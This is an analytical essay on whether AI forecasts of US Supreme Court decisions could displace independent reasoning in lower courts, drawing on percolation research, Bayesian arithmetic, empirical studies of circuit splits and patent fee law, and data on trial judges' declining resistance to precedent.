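# What happens to independent reasoning when AI predicts the final decision-maker

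## The argument that prediction can starve the final authority

Many institutions settle hard questions in stages. Appeal courts rule on a point of law before a supreme court does, referees report on a manuscript before an editor accepts or rejects it, and reviewers check an AI system's output before a responsible person approves it. The final authority is the person or body whose decision ends the matter, and the intermediate layer is the people who examine the question earlier. AI models can now forecast what some final authorities will decide. If people in the intermediate layer adopt these forecasts instead of reasoning for themselves, the final authority may lose the independent reasoning it uses to decide.

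*Following Lower-Court Precedent* (Bruhl, 2014) poses a new question of American federal law, whether a statute that bars "vehicles" from wildlife refuges covers skateboards. Suppose that, over several years, eleven appeal courts each hear both sides, study the statute and write an opinion. Eight decide that the ban covers skateboards and three disagree. If all eleven instead consult one model, which gives a 70 percent chance that the Supreme Court would include skateboards, and all rule that way, the justices learn less from the unanimous rulings than they would have from the eight-to-three split.

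### How a question reaches the Supreme Court

The federal courts have three tiers. The 94 district courts, at the bottom, hold trials and find the facts. The courts of appeals are the next tier up: one for each of 12 regional circuits, plus the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases and other specialised appeals from the whole country, according to U.S. Courts, the judiciary's official website. The example has eleven courts because eleven of the regional circuits are numbered; the other covers the District of Columbia, as the Constitutional Accountability Center's *U.S. Federal Courts 101* explains. Three judges usually hear an appeal. They take no new evidence and decide whether the lower court applied the law correctly. Their ruling binds the district courts and later panels in their own circuit, but judges in other circuits may disagree, as Kastellec (2017) explains in *The Judicial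 Hierarchy*. A circuit split occurs when two circuits give opposite answers to the same legal question.

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases. A losing party petitions for a writ of certiorari, an order that brings the case up for review, and four of the nine justices must vote to grant it. According to the Supreme Court's *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025), parties filed 3,856 cases in the term that began in October 2024 and the justices heard argument in 73, while the regional appeal courts received 41,824 appeals in the year to September 2025. Buehler (2026), in *Supreme Court Caseload Hits 160-Year Low*, reported that the term that began in October 2025 had the fewest argued cases since the Civil War.

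The Supreme Court's *Rules of the Court* (2026) list the reasons for taking a case. The first is a conflict between appeal courts, and another is an important federal question that the justices have not settled. A simple mistake in applying settled law is rarely enough. Grove (2026), in *Certiorari—Necessary, but Legitimate?*, argues that this power of selection turned the Court from a body that resolves disputes into one that declares law. A court that declares law needs to know how a rule will work before imposing it on the whole country, but it has few ways to find out for itself. Clark and Kastellec, in *The Supreme Court and Percolation in the Lower Courts*, therefore treat the lower courts as a source of information as well as courts to be supervised.

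### Answers, reasons and tested facts

The lower courts send the Supreme Court answers, reasons and tested facts. An answer is just the result, such as eight circuits saying yes and three saying no. The justices disagree about how much weight these results deserve. In a 2011 case, a majority called near-unanimity among the appeals courts "entitled to strong consideration". Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in another case that year, objected that the Court does not resolve such questions "by a show of hands". Bruhl quotes both and finds no settled practice.

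Roberts's objection has much less force against reasons, meaning the arguments in the opinions, including those of dissenting judges and of courts that reached the opposite result. A justice who gives no weight to how many courts took each side can still learn from an argument in the eleventh opinion that the first ten missed. The Supreme Court rules require each petition to include an appendix with the lower courts' opinions, findings of fact and conclusions of law. Tested facts come from trials, where each side can challenge the other's evidence, and from experience under a rule. For example, if one circuit has treated skateboards as vehicles for five years, there are disputes on record about scooters and wheelchairs.

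*The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Hildebrandt's remark that legal prediction "does not add its own arguments". Hildebrandt was describing prediction itself, and a present-day language model can also write pages of argument to go with its forecast, some of which may be good. But if the model's task is to predict what the justices will do, the arguments that suit the task are those the justices already favour, so they give the court no independent judgment.

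### The argument in five premises

The full argument, set out below, has five premises, and evidence could refute any of them. Stiglitz, who trained a model to forecast the Supreme Court and then considered how heavy use of such models would affect the law, uses several of these premises.

1. *Independent judgment below informs the final authority.* Independent judgment means an answer that someone reaches from the merits of the question, without copying others or guessing what the authority will say. American lawyers call the consideration of one question by several lower courts percolation, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in 1995 that it may yield "a better informed and more enduring final pronouncement". The premise fails wherever the authority would decide just as well without the opinions from below. Coenen and Davis, in *Percolation's Value*, have already narrowed it: they find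 that the benefits depend heavily on the issue and the context.

2. *A predictor of the authority learns from the authority's past.* Stiglitz used fifteen years of Supreme Court decisions, filings and oral arguments. He thinks it likely that a model of this type would have forecast defeat for the challengers in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the Court abandoned its earlier approval of racially separate schools. A model that foresaw such reversals as reliably as it foresees continuity would refute the premise.

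3. *Forecasts displace judgment below.* Judges may defer to them. Roberts said in March 2026 that ruling against a confident algorithmic forecast might take "a great deal of courage". Litigants may also settle or drop a case that a model expects them to lose, and then no court writes an opinion at all. Against this, researchers could show that judges who see forecasts depart from them as often, and explain themselves as fully, as judges who do not. Stiglitz himself expects the flow of innovative cases to slow rather than stop, and he grants that settling the easy disputes would leave judges more time for the hard ones.

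4. *The authority then hears its own past views.* What looks like the considered opinion of eleven courts is an estimate of the justices' own habits. The justices do have other informants, since the parties, the federal government and outside groups all file briefs. If the briefs make up for what the lower courts no longer provide, the authority does not starve.

5. *Later predictors train on thinner material.* Fewer and emptier opinions make poorer training data. Stiglitz also describes a possible correction: as forecasts get worse, parties misjudge their chances, more of them go to court, and judges write new opinions from which models can learn. He does not assume that the balance would be a healthy one. Forecasts that stayed accurate through years of heavy use would count against this premise.

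The argument depends far more on whether predictions displace independent reasoning than on whether the training data thins. Displacement is a question of fact about how people behave, since a judge can read a forecast and still work through the case. The thinning only makes the harm grow, and the argument does not need it, because an authority that hears its own views repeated is worse informed from the first year.

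### The arithmetic of independent and copied answers

Clark and Kastellec model the Supreme Court as a learner that applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A simple version of their set-up is enough here. There are two possible rules, A and B, one of them correct. The authority starts with even odds. Each lower court picks the correct rule 60 percent of the time, whichever rule that is, and no court's mistakes depend on another's. A vote for A is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if A is correct as it is if B is correct. So every vote for A multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and every vote for B divides them by 1.5:

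odds on A = 1.5 ^ (votes for A − votes for B)

Confidence depends only on the margin between the two sides. An 8 to 3 split has a margin of five, so the odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a confidence of 88 percent.

When all eleven rulings copy one AI model's answer, ten of them add nothing, because the authority could have predicted every ruling once it knew that answer. If the model is right about the merits 60 percent of the time, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5 only once. If the model repeats what the authority already thinks, its answer is equally likely whether A or B is correct, so the odds do not change. This corresponds to the case in Clark and Kastellec's model where lower courts err half the time and the Supreme Court learns nothing from them.

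| What the authority receives | Odds on the favoured rule | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent courts, 6 to 5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Independent courts, 8 to 3 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| Independent courts, 11 to 0 | 86 to 1 | 99% |
| Eleven copies of a model right 60% of the time on the merits | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Eleven copies of the authority's own leaning | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Unanimity among courts that share such a model is no stronger evidence than a 6 to 5 split among courts that reason independently. A second danger is that an authority unaware of the copying will treat eleven matching rulings as independent and feel 99 percent sure, when 60 percent or less is justified.

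These figures illustrate a mechanism, and nobody has measured the 60 percent. Real appeal judges also read rulings from other circuits and sometimes find them persuasive, so eleven courts never give eleven fully independent opinions. Clark and Kastellec warn that courts that follow one another can produce an information cascade, in which each court sets aside its own view because the earlier rulings all agree. This can happen without AI. The arithmetic also counts only the courts' answers and leaves out their reasoning. If one careful dissent can change a justice's mind, the loss from copying is larger than the table shows.

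### When the shared model is better than the courts

The conclusion reverses if the shared model is right 90 percent of the time on the merits. Eleven copies of its answer then justify 90 percent confidence, slightly more than the 8 to 3 split does. On average the gap is wider, because independent courts often divide more closely. An authority that simply followed the majority of eleven such courts would be right about 75 percent of the time, so any shared model that is right more often than that on the merits is a better guide than their vote, however little independence is left.

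The need for uniformity also weighs against waiting for more rulings. While a circuit split lasts, people with identical cases get different treatment depending on where they live, and Clark and Kastellec include that harm in their model. They find that waiting for another ruling is worth most when lower courts are neither very accurate nor very prone to error. If a source is right nine times in ten, waiting is worth much less. Predictable law also helps people comply with the rules and settle disputes without a trial.

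All of this depends on how often a model is right about the merits, but forecasters report how often it predicts the decision. Stiglitz's model correctly predicted the Supreme Court's decision in 82 percent of cases in the term that began in October 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how often the Court was right. Suppose an authority reaches the correct answer 60 percent of the time, a model predicts its decisions with 90 percent accuracy, and the model's errors are unrelated to the merits. The model gives the correct answer when it predicts correctly and the authority is right (0.9 × 0.6), or when it predicts incorrectly and the authority is wrong (0.1 × 0.4), for a total of 58 percent. Even a model that predicted the authority perfectly would be correct only 60 percent of the time.

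The argument can hold even if, as a sceptic may say, law has no merits apart from what the highest court decides. Oliver Wendell Holmes encouraged that view in 1897, when he described law from the standpoint of a "bad man" who wants only to know what the courts will do to him. That definition is perhaps enough for a litigant, but it doesn't help the justices, because they do not settle an open question by predicting their own decision. Clark and Kastellec avoid the dispute by defining the correct rule as the one the Supreme Court would choose if it had no uncertainty about which rule it preferred. On that definition, the merits can depend on the justices' own values, but there is still a gap between what they would decide today and what they would decide if they knew more. Independent judgment in the lower courts helps to close that gap.

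A harder objection is that a model trained on the Court's past decisions may have learned how well-informed justices decide, because those decisions came after years of argument in the lower courts. Its forecast would then contain some information that the justices do not yet have, and only in the worst case would it just repeat what they already think. This is plausible for questions that resemble old ones. But on a new question, the lower courts have not yet produced the arguments and facts that would have informed the justices, and the model has nothing to reconstruct them from.

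The arithmetic gives no reason to ban a good model. If the 90 percent model and an 8 to 3 majority of independent courts agree, and their errors are unrelated, the odds that they are right multiply to about 68 to 1, or nearly 99 percent. The authority does best with both the forecast and the courts' independent judgments, so it matters how the forecast is introduced.

### Four ways prediction enters

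This argument is about forecasts of what the final authority will decide. *Predicting, Up and Down*, an article that draws on a survey of nearly 200 sitting US judges, calls this "predicting up". "Predicting down" means forecasting what the person before the court will do, such as whether a defendant will turn up for trial. A tool that predicts down can weaken a judge's own reasoning, but it does not feed the authority's views back to the authority.

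Prediction can replace the intermediate layer, as in the skateboard example. The forecast then becomes the ruling, so one opinion replaces eleven, and the reasons and tested facts that the eleven would have provided are lost.

The final authority can also use the model as an adviser. Judges see the forecast and remain free to reject it, so the damage to independent reasoning depends on how many defer. If six of the eleven judges follow the model and five reason for themselves, the authority has at most six separate answers. It may be unable to tell which five to trust as independent, because a judge who deferred can still write a full opinion supporting the result.

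Rewards for agreement affect judges even without prediction software. Kastellec reports that political scientists usually assume lower-court judges dislike reversal, and a judge who wants to avoid it has a reason to guess what the court above will do. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes a respectable version of this motive, in which judges should get the law right but also spare litigants the expense of rulings that will probably be overturned. Eleven judges who all guess in this way may do so quite independently of one another, and the justices would learn a good deal about themselves from the resulting rulings.

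Filtering changes which lower-level decisions reach the final authority, but leaves the reasoning behind them intact. People have long done this filtering. At the Supreme Court, law clerks screen out more than 97 percent of appeals before the justices consider them, according to the Brennan Center's *How Cases Get to the Supreme Court*. *Statistical Precedent* (2020) proposes a machine filter for the appeal courts, a map of a court's past decision patterns that would help judges decide which rulings deserve their limited attention. Such a map could catch careless or eccentric decisions that tired judges now miss. It would be less useful where the pattern itself has gone wrong, because a ruling that follows an outdated pattern would not stand out as needing review.

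## What the US Supreme Court learns from lower courts

Lawyers argued over the first premise, that a final decision-maker learns from independent judgments made below it, long before software could forecast a Supreme Court decision. William Rehnquist, then an associate justice, wrote in 1986 that percolation, the practice of letting several lower courts consider a question before the Supreme Court does, "makes very little sense in the legal world in which we live". The Court has sometimes acted on the opposite view. In *Box v. Planned Parenthood*, a 2019 abortion case, it declined to answer one question, citing its ordinary practice of passing over issues that other appeal courts have not yet considered. Coenen and Davis quote both. Researchers can study this disagreement without AI by asking what the justices gain from waiting and how they use the lower courts' rulings.

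### When to stop waiting

Clark and Kastellec treat the timing of Supreme Court review as an optimal-stopping problem, a choice about when to stop gathering information and act. A drug regulator faces the same kind of choice when it can approve a medicine now or ask for more data. Their model runs in rounds:

1. A lower court meets a legal question that no court has answered, and picks rule A or rule B.
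2. The losing party asks the Supreme Court to review the case.
3. The Court revises its belief about which rule is better, then takes the case or declines it.
4. If it takes the case, it chooses a rule for the whole country and the process ends. If it declines, another lower court faces the question and the next round begins.

The Court wants to choose the right rule, and suffers a loss L if it chooses the wrong one. Waiting also has a price. Each round in which the question stays open costs k, because the country has no settled rule. Each round in which the Court lets a conflict between lower courts continue costs a further c. If the second ruling creates a conflict and the Court steps in only after the fifth, it pays 4k + 3c. The expected cost of stopping after ruling number t is then:

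(chance of choosing the wrong rule × L) + (t − 1) × k + (rounds of tolerated conflict × c)

More rulings tend to shrink the first term, but the penalty for waiting grows. The Court does best to wait while its belief lies in an uncertain middle range, and to stop once it is sure enough of either rule. To find that range, Clark and Kastellec limit the number of rulings to ten and work backwards. Because the Court must decide after the tenth ruling, they can calculate its best choice after the ninth, then the eighth, and so on to the first.

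In these simulations, a conflict between circuits gives the Court a reason to wait if it arises early and to act if it arises late. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that a conflict makes the Court more likely to step in.

For example, suppose again that each lower court is right 60 percent of the time, and that the first court picks rule A and the second picks rule B. If the Supreme Court decides now, it has a 50 percent chance of choosing the wrong rule. One more independent ruling would cut that to 40 percent, so the Court should wait if another round does less than a tenth as much harm as a wrong rule would.

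Now suppose that the first five courts pick A and the sixth picks B. The odds on A are still about 5 to 1. Even if the four remaining courts all picked B, they would only produce a tie, so B could not become the better choice. Waiting for them would delay the Court's decision and prolong the conflict with no benefit.

### What fails when courts copy each other

In the model, each lower court reaches its answer independently of the earlier ones. If the third court instead copies the second after the early conflict, the chance of error stays at 50 percent despite the extra round of delay. If the Court knows about the copying, it should step in at the first conflict, because waiting does as much harm as before and gives it no new information. If it doesn't know, it will keep waiting and then mistake the repeated answer for confirmation, as the arithmetic of copied answers showed.

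Copying can also hide a question from the Court. If every later court follows the first, no conflict appears, and Bruhl writes that conflict is probably the most important factor in the Court's choice of cases. A rule that only one court has examined and ten others have adopted could then stand for years as settled law. Shared forecasts would also hide questions, because courts that rely on the same forecast have little reason to disagree.

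Real courts fall somewhere between independence and copying, because judges also value uniformity. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, wrote in 1987 that it follows other circuits "whenever we can". Bruhl therefore warns that a lopsided majority may reflect courts following one another, and that judges on the same three-member panel may also defer to each other. This deference leaves fewer effectively independent opinions, though those still have value. Any loss from prediction would add to this existing loss.

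Lower courts may also be answering a different question from the one before the justices. Supreme Court precedent binds them, so they spend much of their time reading the Court's earlier opinions closely. American trial judges have also become less willing over the decades to question those opinions. The Supreme Court, however, can change its own precedents. Bruhl's example is *Padilla v. Kentucky*, a 2010 case about whether a defence lawyer must warn a client that pleading guilty could lead to deportation. The lower courts had overwhelmingly agreed on an answer, and the justices rejected it. Bruhl thinks the consensus deserved little weight because the Court had little use for lower courts' views on what its own decisions implied.

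How much the justices learn from a ruling also depends on which court issued it. In a second version of their model, Clark and Kastellec give judges political leanings. The justices learn little from a ruling that fits a court's known leaning, because the court might have reached it whatever the merits. A ruling against the leaning is more informative, just as a hawk's support for a peace treaty carries more weight than a dove's. This signal depends on the judges having assessed the merits themselves. If a conservative panel reaches a liberal result because an AI model predicted that the Supreme Court would, the ruling looks like a considered change of mind but reflects only the prediction.

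### How long the Court waited

Clark and Kastellec tested the timing result with data from *The influence of jurisprudential considerations on supreme court decisionmaking* (Lindquist and Klein, 2006). The data covered the Court's decisions from 1985 to 1995 in which the majority said it was settling a circuit split, and included every circuit ruling on each question. This gave Clark and Kastellec 336 questions and 1,500 rulings.

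The Court stepped in as soon as a conflict among lower courts appeared on 47 percent of the 336 questions, and let more courts rule on the rest. It stepped in immediately 46 percent of the time when the second ruling on a question created the conflict, and 71 percent of the time when the seventh ruling did.

The pattern fits the model, though other explanations are possible. Few conflicts first appear as late as the seventh ruling, so the 71 percent rests on a small number of cases. A question that seven courts have faced also keeps coming up, and the justices may take it because it is important. The data leave out conflicts the Court never resolved. Even if the justices did wait to learn, the test measures only when they acted, not whether waiting led them to better rules.

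In the same data, the Court had about 4.5 rulings to draw on for the average question. Twenty-six percent of the questions had received only two rulings, and just 12 of the 336 had received more than nine, so eleven rulings on a single question would be exceptional. The Court reviews only one or a few of the rulings on a question, so it learns largely from cases it has turned away. It routinely gets this information from law clerks, who write a memorandum on petitions for review. When a party alleges a conflict, the clerks set out its history and which courts took each side.

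With so few rulings, the Court can learn only a modest amount from the outcomes alone. If five independent courts are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 68 percent of the time. The first premise would be weak if the Court learned only from counting votes. Its strength depends much more on the reasons and practical experience that come with the rulings.

### Whether the justices use what they receive

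Lindquist and Klein found that the justices were more likely to follow the reasoning of the majority of circuits, and Bruhl reports from the same study that a position's chances of being adopted rose with its share of support among the lower courts. The justices were also less likely to adopt a position when judges in the circuits on that side had written separately to disagree, and more likely to adopt one that prestigious judges had endorsed. These last two results suggest that the justices consider who wrote the opinions and what they argued, as well as how many circuits took each side.

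Agreement does not prove influence, however, because a clear statute may lead eleven circuits and nine justices to the same answer independently. Justice Antonin Scalia made this objection in 2011, when he wrote that "Clarity of text produces unanimity of Circuits". Lindquist and Klein themselves treated support among the circuits as a measure of legal soundness. Bruhl says the ideal test would be to hide the lower-court rulings from the justices and see whether they agreed with the circuits less often, but nobody can run that test.

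Bruhl looked at cases where the circuits leaned heavily one way. Among cases from October 2010 to June 2013, he found 21 in which one side had at least four more courts than the other, counting questions on which the lower courts were unanimous. The Supreme Court sided with the larger group in 13, or 62 percent. It followed all of the most lopsided majorities but was quite willing to reject a lead of four to six courts. Using a method closer to the earlier study's, Bruhl calculated agreement of about 70 percent for 1985 to 1995 and only slightly more than half for his own period. He puts little trust in the comparison because splits are hard to count.

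The Court is partly responsible for this difficulty, because its opinions sometimes fail to mention that lower courts disagreed. In a 2013 case about how far courts should defer to a federal agency's view of its own powers, the majority opinion left out nearly twenty years of conflicting rulings. Justices also have a reason to mention lower courts that agree with them and leave out those that don't, so Bruhl thinks the 62 percent figure is more likely too high than too low.

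He also looked for opinions that relied on lower courts for support and found them in about forty cases, roughly a sixth of the Court's decisions after full review. In around a third of those cases, the reference was brief and carried no clear weight. Many of the others appeared in dissents, which suggests that the argument often failed to persuade a majority.

The reasons justices gave are more revealing than the totals. Bruhl classified only two opinions as treating agreement among lower courts as evidence that an answer was correct, but twenty-two as using lower-court experience to show that a rule worked tolerably in practice. The second count needs some caution, because an opinion can make this practical argument even when most courts took the other side, and justices find it useful for rebutting predictions of disaster. The practical argument is still the most common one after removing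 the opinions that did not claim a clear majority. These justices seem to have found lower courts more useful for showing how a rule worked than for settling what the law meant.

Calvin, Collins and Corley (2009), in *Lower Court Influence on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much wording the Court's majority opinions from the 2002 to 2004 terms shared with the district and appeal court opinions below. As they expected, the Court's opinions shared more wording with opinions by prestigious judges, with published opinions and with rulings whose politics matched the Court's decision. The software does not show why wording is shared. A justice may repeat a lower court's sentence to adopt its rule, to criticise it or just to recount the facts. Calvin and colleagues also concede that shared wording does not establish cause, because nobody knows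 what the Court would have written if the opinion below had been different.

This kind of borrowing mostly shows the value of one good opinion. Bruhl points out that the Court copies especially from the decision it is reviewing, whether or not most circuits agree with that decision. England and Wales have a single Court of Appeal where the United States has many circuits, and *Lower Court Influence on High Courts* found that the justices of the UK Supreme Court draw extensively on the Court of Appeal's written opinions. A final court can evidently make heavy use of reasoning from below without a dozen parallel courts. But if the intermediate courts supplied only forecasts of its decisions, the final court would not have even one opinion to draw on.

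### The case against waiting

Coenen and Davis accept that percolation can produce useful information, but they argue that the Court should not generally go out of its way to get it, because the benefits outweigh the drawbacks only under limited conditions. They examine nine possible benefits, five informational and four institutional. The table describes each benefit and lists the closest substitute for it.

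| Possible benefit | How waiting could help | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourcing | Many judges' answers are better evidence than one court's | Asking all the circuits directly |
| Factual debiasing | A range of cases stops one unusual set of facts from shaping a general rule | Briefs that describe other situations |
| Experimentation | Different rules operate in different places and show their effects | None that works quickly |
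| Audience reactions | People respond to a ruling before the Court commits itself | Briefs and public commentary |
| Signalling | The pattern of rulings reveals something about the question | Partly, asking the circuits directly |
| Engagement | The Court has more occasions to respond to lower courts' work | Closer attention to the opinions it already has |
| Lower-court skill | Judges improve by deciding hard and prominent cases | Other hard cases |
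| Non-decision | Belief in percolation encourages the Court to leave alone what others can settle | An openly stated policy of restraint |
| Legitimation | The Court can point to agreement below when its decision is controversial | None of the same kind |

Their main objection to the informational benefits is that lower courts are rarely the only source. Once the Court agrees to hear a case, the parties, outside groups and academics produce many of the same arguments, facts and signals. Bruhl adds that specialist lawyers increasingly handle Supreme Court cases, that almost every case attracts briefs from outsiders, and that the federal government files a brief in about three-quarters of the non-constitutional civil cases to which it is not already a party. Collins, Corley and Hamner, in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, also used plagiarism software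 and found that majority opinions adopt language from outsiders' briefs, mainly based on the quality of the argument and a few other features of the brief.

Waiting burdens people who have no interest in helping the Court learn. They go through repeated lawsuits over one question, and nobody can be sure what the law is until the Court decides. Clark and Kastellec give an example from criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. The circuits then split over the consequences, so the standard on appeal depended on where a defendant had committed the crime.

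Enthusiasm for percolation is also fairly recent. In 1891, Congress gave the Court the power to choose which appeal-court decisions to review. Coenen and Davis report that for decades afterwards, lawyers mainly wanted lower courts to respect one another's rulings and keep the law uniform. Those aims conflict with percolation, which needs judges who are willing to disagree.

Coenen and Davis propose a faster way to consult the lower courts. After accepting a case, the Supreme Court could send them a certified question, a formal request for their view on a point of law, and consider the answers before it decides. This would spare the country years of conflicting rulings. When the Court instead refuses a case to let an issue percolate in the lower courts, they want it to say what it hopes to learn and, when it eventually decides the issue, whether the wait helped. These explanations would help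 researchers, who now have to infer the value of waiting from votes, citations and copied phrases.

### Which benefits survive

Certified questions could be a cleaner way to collect the circuits' votes and reasons than ordinary litigation. If all the circuits answered at the same time, no court could copy an earlier one. They would still need to reason for themselves, because simultaneous answers based on the same AI forecast of the Supreme Court's decision would be no more independent than successive ones.

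Experience under a rule is much harder to replace. A certified question can elicit judges' opinions, but it cannot show what happens when people live under a rule for years. A brief can report that experience only if people have already lived under the rule. Bruhl's count of the justices' reasons also suggests that this experience matters, since practical experience is what they most often took from lower courts.

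Briefs are also an incomplete substitute for lower-court opinions, because lawyers write them to win, whereas judges have to decide after hearing both sides. Lawyers build their arguments partly from earlier opinions. They show the Court where circuits disagree, borrow the best reasoning on their side and attack the weakest on the other. If lower courts stopped producing those opinions, briefs could get worse too. How much worse is unknown, because Coenen and Davis compare briefs with percolation in a system that has plenty of both.

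Two of the institutional benefits would suffer if forecasts replaced judgment. Judges who defer to a forecast in hard cases would get less practice at deciding them. The Court also could no longer gain legitimacy by pointing to agreement among lower courts, because agreement reached by predicting the justices would add no authority beyond the justices' own. The other two benefits seem less at risk, because the Court can leave minor questions alone for many reasons and can respond to lower-court opinions more fully whenever it likes.

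The sceptical case therefore narrows the premise but doesn't refute it. The Court has good substitutes for much of the legal argument that percolation provides, but weaker ones for disinterested judgment and hardly any for experience. The loss of percolation would be greatest on new questions whose practical effects are uncertain, and small on technical questions where the competing readings are already clear and people mainly need an answer.

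### The same words in patent and trademark law

In 1982 Congress gave all patent appeals to a new court, the Federal Circuit, and so ended percolation in patent law. Dreyfuss (2013) explains in *Percolation, Uniformity, and Coherent Adjudication* that Congress did this because some regional courts were more than four times as favourable to patent holders as others, which led litigants to shop for the best forum. Daniel Meador, one of the new court's main architects, called percolation "a euphemism for incoherence".

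The new court can be compared with the regional circuits because patent and trademark law happen to contain an identical sentence on legal fees. In American litigation each side normally pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Section 285 of the Patent Act, enacted in 1952, allows a court to make the loser pay the winner's legal fees in "exceptional cases". In 1974 Congress put the same sentence into the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Trademark appeals continued to go to the regional circuits, so from 1982 one court interpreted the sentence for patents while many courts interpreted it for trademarks.

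The patent and trademark cases diverged. From 1946 to 1982, under the regional circuits, the law on attorney's fees in patent cases was fairly stable and caused little controversy. The Federal Circuit then gradually made it more rigid. By 2005 it was refusing fees unless the losing side had committed serious misconduct or had brought a case that was both objectively baseless and in bad faith. Courts hearing trademark cases disagreed with one another more, but they generally gave trial judges more discretion.

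In 2014 the Supreme Court decided two patent cases on the subject. In *Octane Fitness v. ICON Health & Fitness*, it threw out the rigid test and held that an exceptional case is one that stands out from others, which trial judges should identify by looking at all the circumstances. In *Highmark v. Allcare Health Management Systems*, it required appeal courts to defer to the trial judge's decision. The trademark rulings and the patent rulings from before 1982 had been closer to these conclusions than the Federal Circuit's rulings.

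The older patent rulings strengthen the comparison. Regional courts decided fees in patent suits for decades without adopting the later test, and a different court took over in 1982. Patent suits are expensive and technical, and judges may have good reasons to treat them differently, but the older rulings suggest that the subject matter doesn't explain the whole difference.

However, patent law lost its parallel courts and gained a specialised one at the same time. Judges who see many patent cases may become too confident in fixed rules or too eager to make policy, and this might happen even if there were ten rival patent courts. A generalist court with a monopoly on patent cases might have avoided the problem. Only the loss of parallel courts bears on percolation, and the comparison cannot separate its effects from those of specialisation.

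The Supreme Court's choice of cases also skews the evidence. The Court usually takes a case because something seems to have gone wrong, and the fee rule may have reached the justices because it was one of the Federal Circuit's worst. A fair test of percolation would include questions the Federal Circuit handled well on its own.

Dreyfuss reports that in the Federal Circuit's first fifteen years, the Supreme Court heard eight cases involving patent issues, four of them purely procedural. In the next fifteen it heard 28, and in more than 80 percent of the cases it considered, it reversed, changed or seriously questioned the Federal Circuit's approach. Bruhl reports that the Court reversed 70 to 75 percent of all the cases it heard in recent years. The gap between the two figures is not strong evidence that the Federal Circuit was unusually poor, because Dreyfuss's figure also includes decisions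 that only questioned its approach.

Dreyfuss's account of what happens after a reversal is more persuasive. The Supreme Court usually announces a broad principle and leaves lower courts to work out the details. In most fields several circuits do this, and the better solutions can spread, but in patent law the court that was just overruled does it alone. She describes that court as swinging between extremes on some issues and never settling on an approach to others, so having a single court did not even guarantee consistency.

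The hardest problem for the fee experiment is that it measures the quality of the lower courts' law by agreement with what the Supreme Court later decided. The justices may have been wrong about fees. Trademark law also matched their answer partly because they had drawn on it, so their decision was not an independent test. In *Octane Fitness*, they supported their reading of "exceptional" with a 1985 trademark ruling from the appeal court for the District of Columbia. Ruth Bader Ginsburg had written that ruling and Scalia had joined it, and by 2014 both were on the Supreme Court.

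That citation is useful evidence for the first premise, though. The justices had only one appeal court to learn from on the patent question, and they found a different reading of the same words in a neighbouring field, where other judges had interpreted them separately. They also cited a dictionary for the meaning, so they might have reached that reading without the 1985 opinion.

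## How US trial judges stopped questioning higher courts

A supreme court can learn from lower-court judges' disagreement only if they put it in writing. In the mid-twentieth century, American trial judges resisted higher courts' rulings about as often as they followed them. By 2012 they followed more than nine in ten. *The Vanishing Common Law Judge?* (Devins and Klein, 2017) traced this change through eighty years of opinions, all written before modern AI. The study bears on the third premise because it suggests that independent reasoning in lower courts can decline, though forecasts played no part in this decline.

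Federal trial judges, who sit in the district courts, must follow the precedents, or earlier rulings, of the Supreme Court and of their own circuit's appeal court, but first they must decide whether a precedent covers the case in front of them. A judge who finds a difference that matters "distinguishes" the precedent and does not apply it. In traditional common-law judging, many such decisions set a rule's limits. Trial judges hear far more cases than appeal judges, so they have the most chances to find where a rule works badly.

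### How resistance reached the justices

In 1967, in a case about the bicycle maker Schwinn, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer automatically broke antitrust law if it sold goods to a dealer and then restricted where or to whom the dealer could resell them. By the end of 1976, lower courts had followed the ruling 23 times and distinguished it 35 times, meaning they found that it didn't apply to the case before them. The Supreme Court abandoned the rule in 1977, in *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania*. The justices noted that several federal courts had "sought to limit" the rule's reach, and they wanted to consider the question in light of "the experience of the past 10 years".

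When judges distinguish a precedent, they have to explain why the new case is different, and together these explanations show the justices where the rule causes problems. Judges can reach the same result by ignoring the precedent without saying so, but then the justices don't learn about those problems from their opinions.

Trial judges sometimes resisted Supreme Court rulings that appeal judges generally followed. In *United States v. Rabinowitz* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a search in which federal agents arrested a man at his office and went through his desk, safe and filing cabinets without a search warrant. Over the next two decades, appeal courts followed the ruling 13 times and distinguished it five times, while district courts followed it four times and distinguished it seven times. To distinguish a ruling is to find that it doesn't apply because the facts of the new case are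 different. The Supreme Court overruled *Rabinowitz* in 1969.

Devins and Klein concede that the Court might have changed its mind in both cases without any prompting. The evidence of influence is stronger for *Schwinn*, because the justices mentioned the lower courts' resistance. But they also mentioned heavy criticism from scholars, so they had more than one source of doubt.

### Counting the citations

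Devins and Klein took a random sample of 200 district court cases from every tenth year between 1932 and 2012. They then used Shepard's Citations, a commercial service whose editors label how each opinion treats the earlier cases it cites. One label marks precedents that the judge followed as controlling. Four others mark some degree of resistance:

- distinguished: the judge found that the facts differed or called for a different application of the law;
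- limited: the judge confined the precedent's reasoning to particular circumstances;
- questioned: the judge doubted that the precedent was still valid after later events;
- criticised: the judge disagreed with its reasoning or result.

The study left out bare citations, which had become much more common. The average opinion cited 0.8 cases from the circuit's appeal court in 1932 and 6.8 in 2012, often in long strings with no discussion. The study also left out precedents that a higher court or a statute had already overturned, since a judge needs no independence to reject those.

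The table shows how many precedents judges resisted, out of all those they either followed or resisted.

| Year | Appeal-court precedents resisted | Supreme Court precedents resisted |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| 1942 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 24 of 41 (59%) |
| 1952 | 9 of 17 (53%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| 1962 | 13 of 19 (68%) | 25 of 49 (51%) |
| 1972 | 17 of 30 (57%) | 32 of 69 (46%) |
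| 1982 | 14 of 37 (38%) | 18 of 58 (31%) |
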